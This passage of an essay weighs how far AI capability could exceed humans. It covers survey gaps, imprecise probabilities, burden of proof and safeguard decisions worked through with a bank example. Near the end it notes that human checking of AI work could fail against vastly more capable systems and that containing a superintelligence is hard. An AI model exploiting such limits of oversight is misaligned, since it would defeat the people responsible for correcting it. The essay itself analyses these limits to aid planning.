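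The sample is another problem, because only 15 percent of the people they contacted in 2023 took part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. We can't correct for these gaps because we don't know how the missing people would have answered.

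The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is mainly evidence about how fast AI is improving, not how capable it can become. But anyone who thought today's methods were close to their ceiling should have expected progress to slow down, so the results count somewhat against a low ceiling for those methods.

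The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them saw at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter put the chance at 30 percent or less.

### Using a range of probabilities

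In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge work at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He is much less willing to say how fast recursive self-improvement would go, which he calls one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He thinks the process could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

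Some philosophers and statisticians think we shouldn't force ourselves to choose a single number in such cases. They recommend imprecise probabilities, which means keeping several priors and reporting the resulting range of answers. We update every prior when new evidence arrives, which may narrow the range.

In our example, we could keep the flat, cautious and halving priors, and the one that spreads probability evenly over mistakes per step. The chance that the ceiling is more than one order above the best human is then between 10 and 92 percent, depending on the prior. Suppose again that a system passes two orders. The chance that the ceiling is above five orders is 73 percent under the flat and cautious priors, about 12 percent under the halving prior and 0.1 percent under the one based on mistakes per step. We would therefore have to give this chance as a range, from 0.1 to 73 percent.

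This answer isn't very helpful, but it contains information that a single number leaves out. We might give a 50 percent chance to a fair coin landing heads and to the ceiling being above some level. Reasonable people would agree about the coin because we know why its chance is 50 percent, but they could put the chance for the ceiling at 10 or 90 percent.

We could average the priors to get back to a single number, but we would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and we have no better basis for that than we had for choosing a prior. The ends of the range are also partly arbitrary, because they depend on which priors we include. Including every possible prior would not solve this, because however capable a system became, some priors would put the ceiling almost certainly just above it and others almost certainly far higher. The range would then stay at 0 to 100 percent whatever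 happened, and we could never learn anything about the ceiling.

Critics also point out that we have to act, and that any action amounts to a bet on some probability. Defenders reply that a person can choose without a precise belief. If one option has the better expected result under every prior in the set, they recommend taking it. If the best option depends on the prior, they say the probabilities don't settle the matter, and we can decide on other grounds, such as which option would be easier to reverse.

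### Who has to prove their case?

People who expect a high ceiling often say that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects AI to stop near the human level, since we have no reason to think that level is special. Thorstad puts the burden on advocates of the singularity hypothesis. He writes that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that we should consider the hypothesis unlikely until its advocates provide it. Showing that a singularity is physically possible, or that our evidence fails to rule it out, isn't enough to meet this burden.

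Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability. We can then calculate how strong the evidence has to be:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

If we start by giving a claim a 1 percent chance, we need evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false before we should consider the claim as likely as not. If we start at 20 percent, we need evidence that is only 4 times as likely. So the two sides can't settle who has the burden of proof until they agree on the starting probability, which is what they disagree about.

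The argument that a ceiling near the human level would be a coincidence also depends on the prior. If we spread the probability evenly over 13 orders of magnitude in steps per mistake, there is a 0.3 percent chance that the best possible system would complete at most 10 percent more steps per mistake than the best human. That would be a remarkable coincidence. If we instead spread the probability evenly over mistakes per step, the chance is 9 percent, which is unlikely but not remarkable.

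The two sides are also partly discussing different claims. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. To show how strong such claims can be, he describes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Someone can reject both the hypothesis and the model and still think the ceiling is very high.

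Suppose we give an 80 percent chance to a ceiling at least two orders of magnitude above the best humans. If the ceiling is that high, suppose self-improvement has a 50 percent chance of ever reaching that level, and if it does, a 20 percent chance of doing so quickly. The chance of all three is 8 percent. We would then agree with Thorstad that a rapid explosion is unlikely, and with his opponents that AI probably doesn't have to stop near the human level.

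Anyone who puts the ceiling at a particular height, low or high, needs evidence for it. "We have no reason to expect a stop at the human level" is a fair reply to someone who is sure that AI will stop there, but it doesn't justify being sure that AI will go a million times further.

### Decisions that don't depend on the ceiling's height

For many practical purposes, the difference between a high ceiling and a very high one doesn't matter. A bank might worry about attackers who must get 100 steps right in a row to break into its computers. The table shows how often the best human and some better systems would succeed at this task and at one with a million steps.

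| System | Mistakes | Success at 100 steps | Success at a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1 in 100 steps | 37 percent | Practically never |
| Twice as good | 1 in 200 steps | 61 percent | Practically never |
| Ten times as good | 1 in 1,000 steps | 90 percent | Practically never |
| 100,000 times as good | 1 in 10 million steps | Over 99.99 percent | 90 percent |

If the bank is worried only about 100-step attacks, it needs to know whether machines could become a few times better than people, but it hardly matters whether they could become 100,000 times better. The height of the ceiling matters much more to someone worried about jobs with a million steps.

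We can also check whether a different prior would change a decision. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent a $20 million loss, but only if someone builds a system more than twice as good as the best human. It is worth buying if the chance of this is above 5 percent. A second safeguard has the same cost and benefit but is useful only against a system more than 100,000 times as good as the best human. The table gives the chance that the ceiling is high enough for each system to be possible. For the cautious prior, we assume that the half of the probability below one order of magnitude is also spread evenly.

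| Prior | Ceiling more than twice the best human | Ceiling more than 100,000 times the best human |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 98 percent | 62 percent |
| Cautious | 85 percent | 33 percent |
| Halving | 81 percent | 3 percent |
| Even over mistakes per step | 50 percent | 0.001 percent |

A system can be possible without anyone ever building it. But even if the chance of someone building it were only one in five, the bank would have at least a 10 percent chance of needing the first safeguard under every prior, so it should buy that safeguard and needn't argue about the ceiling. With the same one-in-five chance, the safeguard against far stronger systems is worth buying under the flat and cautious priors but not under the other two.

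Many real decisions resemble the first safeguard. Wherever the ceiling is, companies should protect their computers against AI that is somewhat better than the best human hackers, and governments should prepare for AI that is somewhat more persuasive than the best campaigners. The same is true of planning for a much larger research workforce. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI systems no more capable than the people they replace multiply each human researcher's work 900-fold.

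The height of the ceiling matters more for plans that have to keep working however capable AI becomes. For example, having people check the work of a company's AI systems could work well if the systems are twice as good as the checkers but fail if they are 100,000 times as good. A plan to contain a superintelligence permanently has the same problem, because it has to work against the most capable system anyone will ever build.

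Sometimes we can avoid the problem by waiting. The bank could buy the first safeguard now and decide about the second once it sees a system pass one or two orders of magnitude. This only works if the bank has time to react. If AI made ten years of progress in one year, a safeguard that takes two years to install would come too late. Whether to wait may therefore depend more on the speed of progress than on the height of the ceiling.
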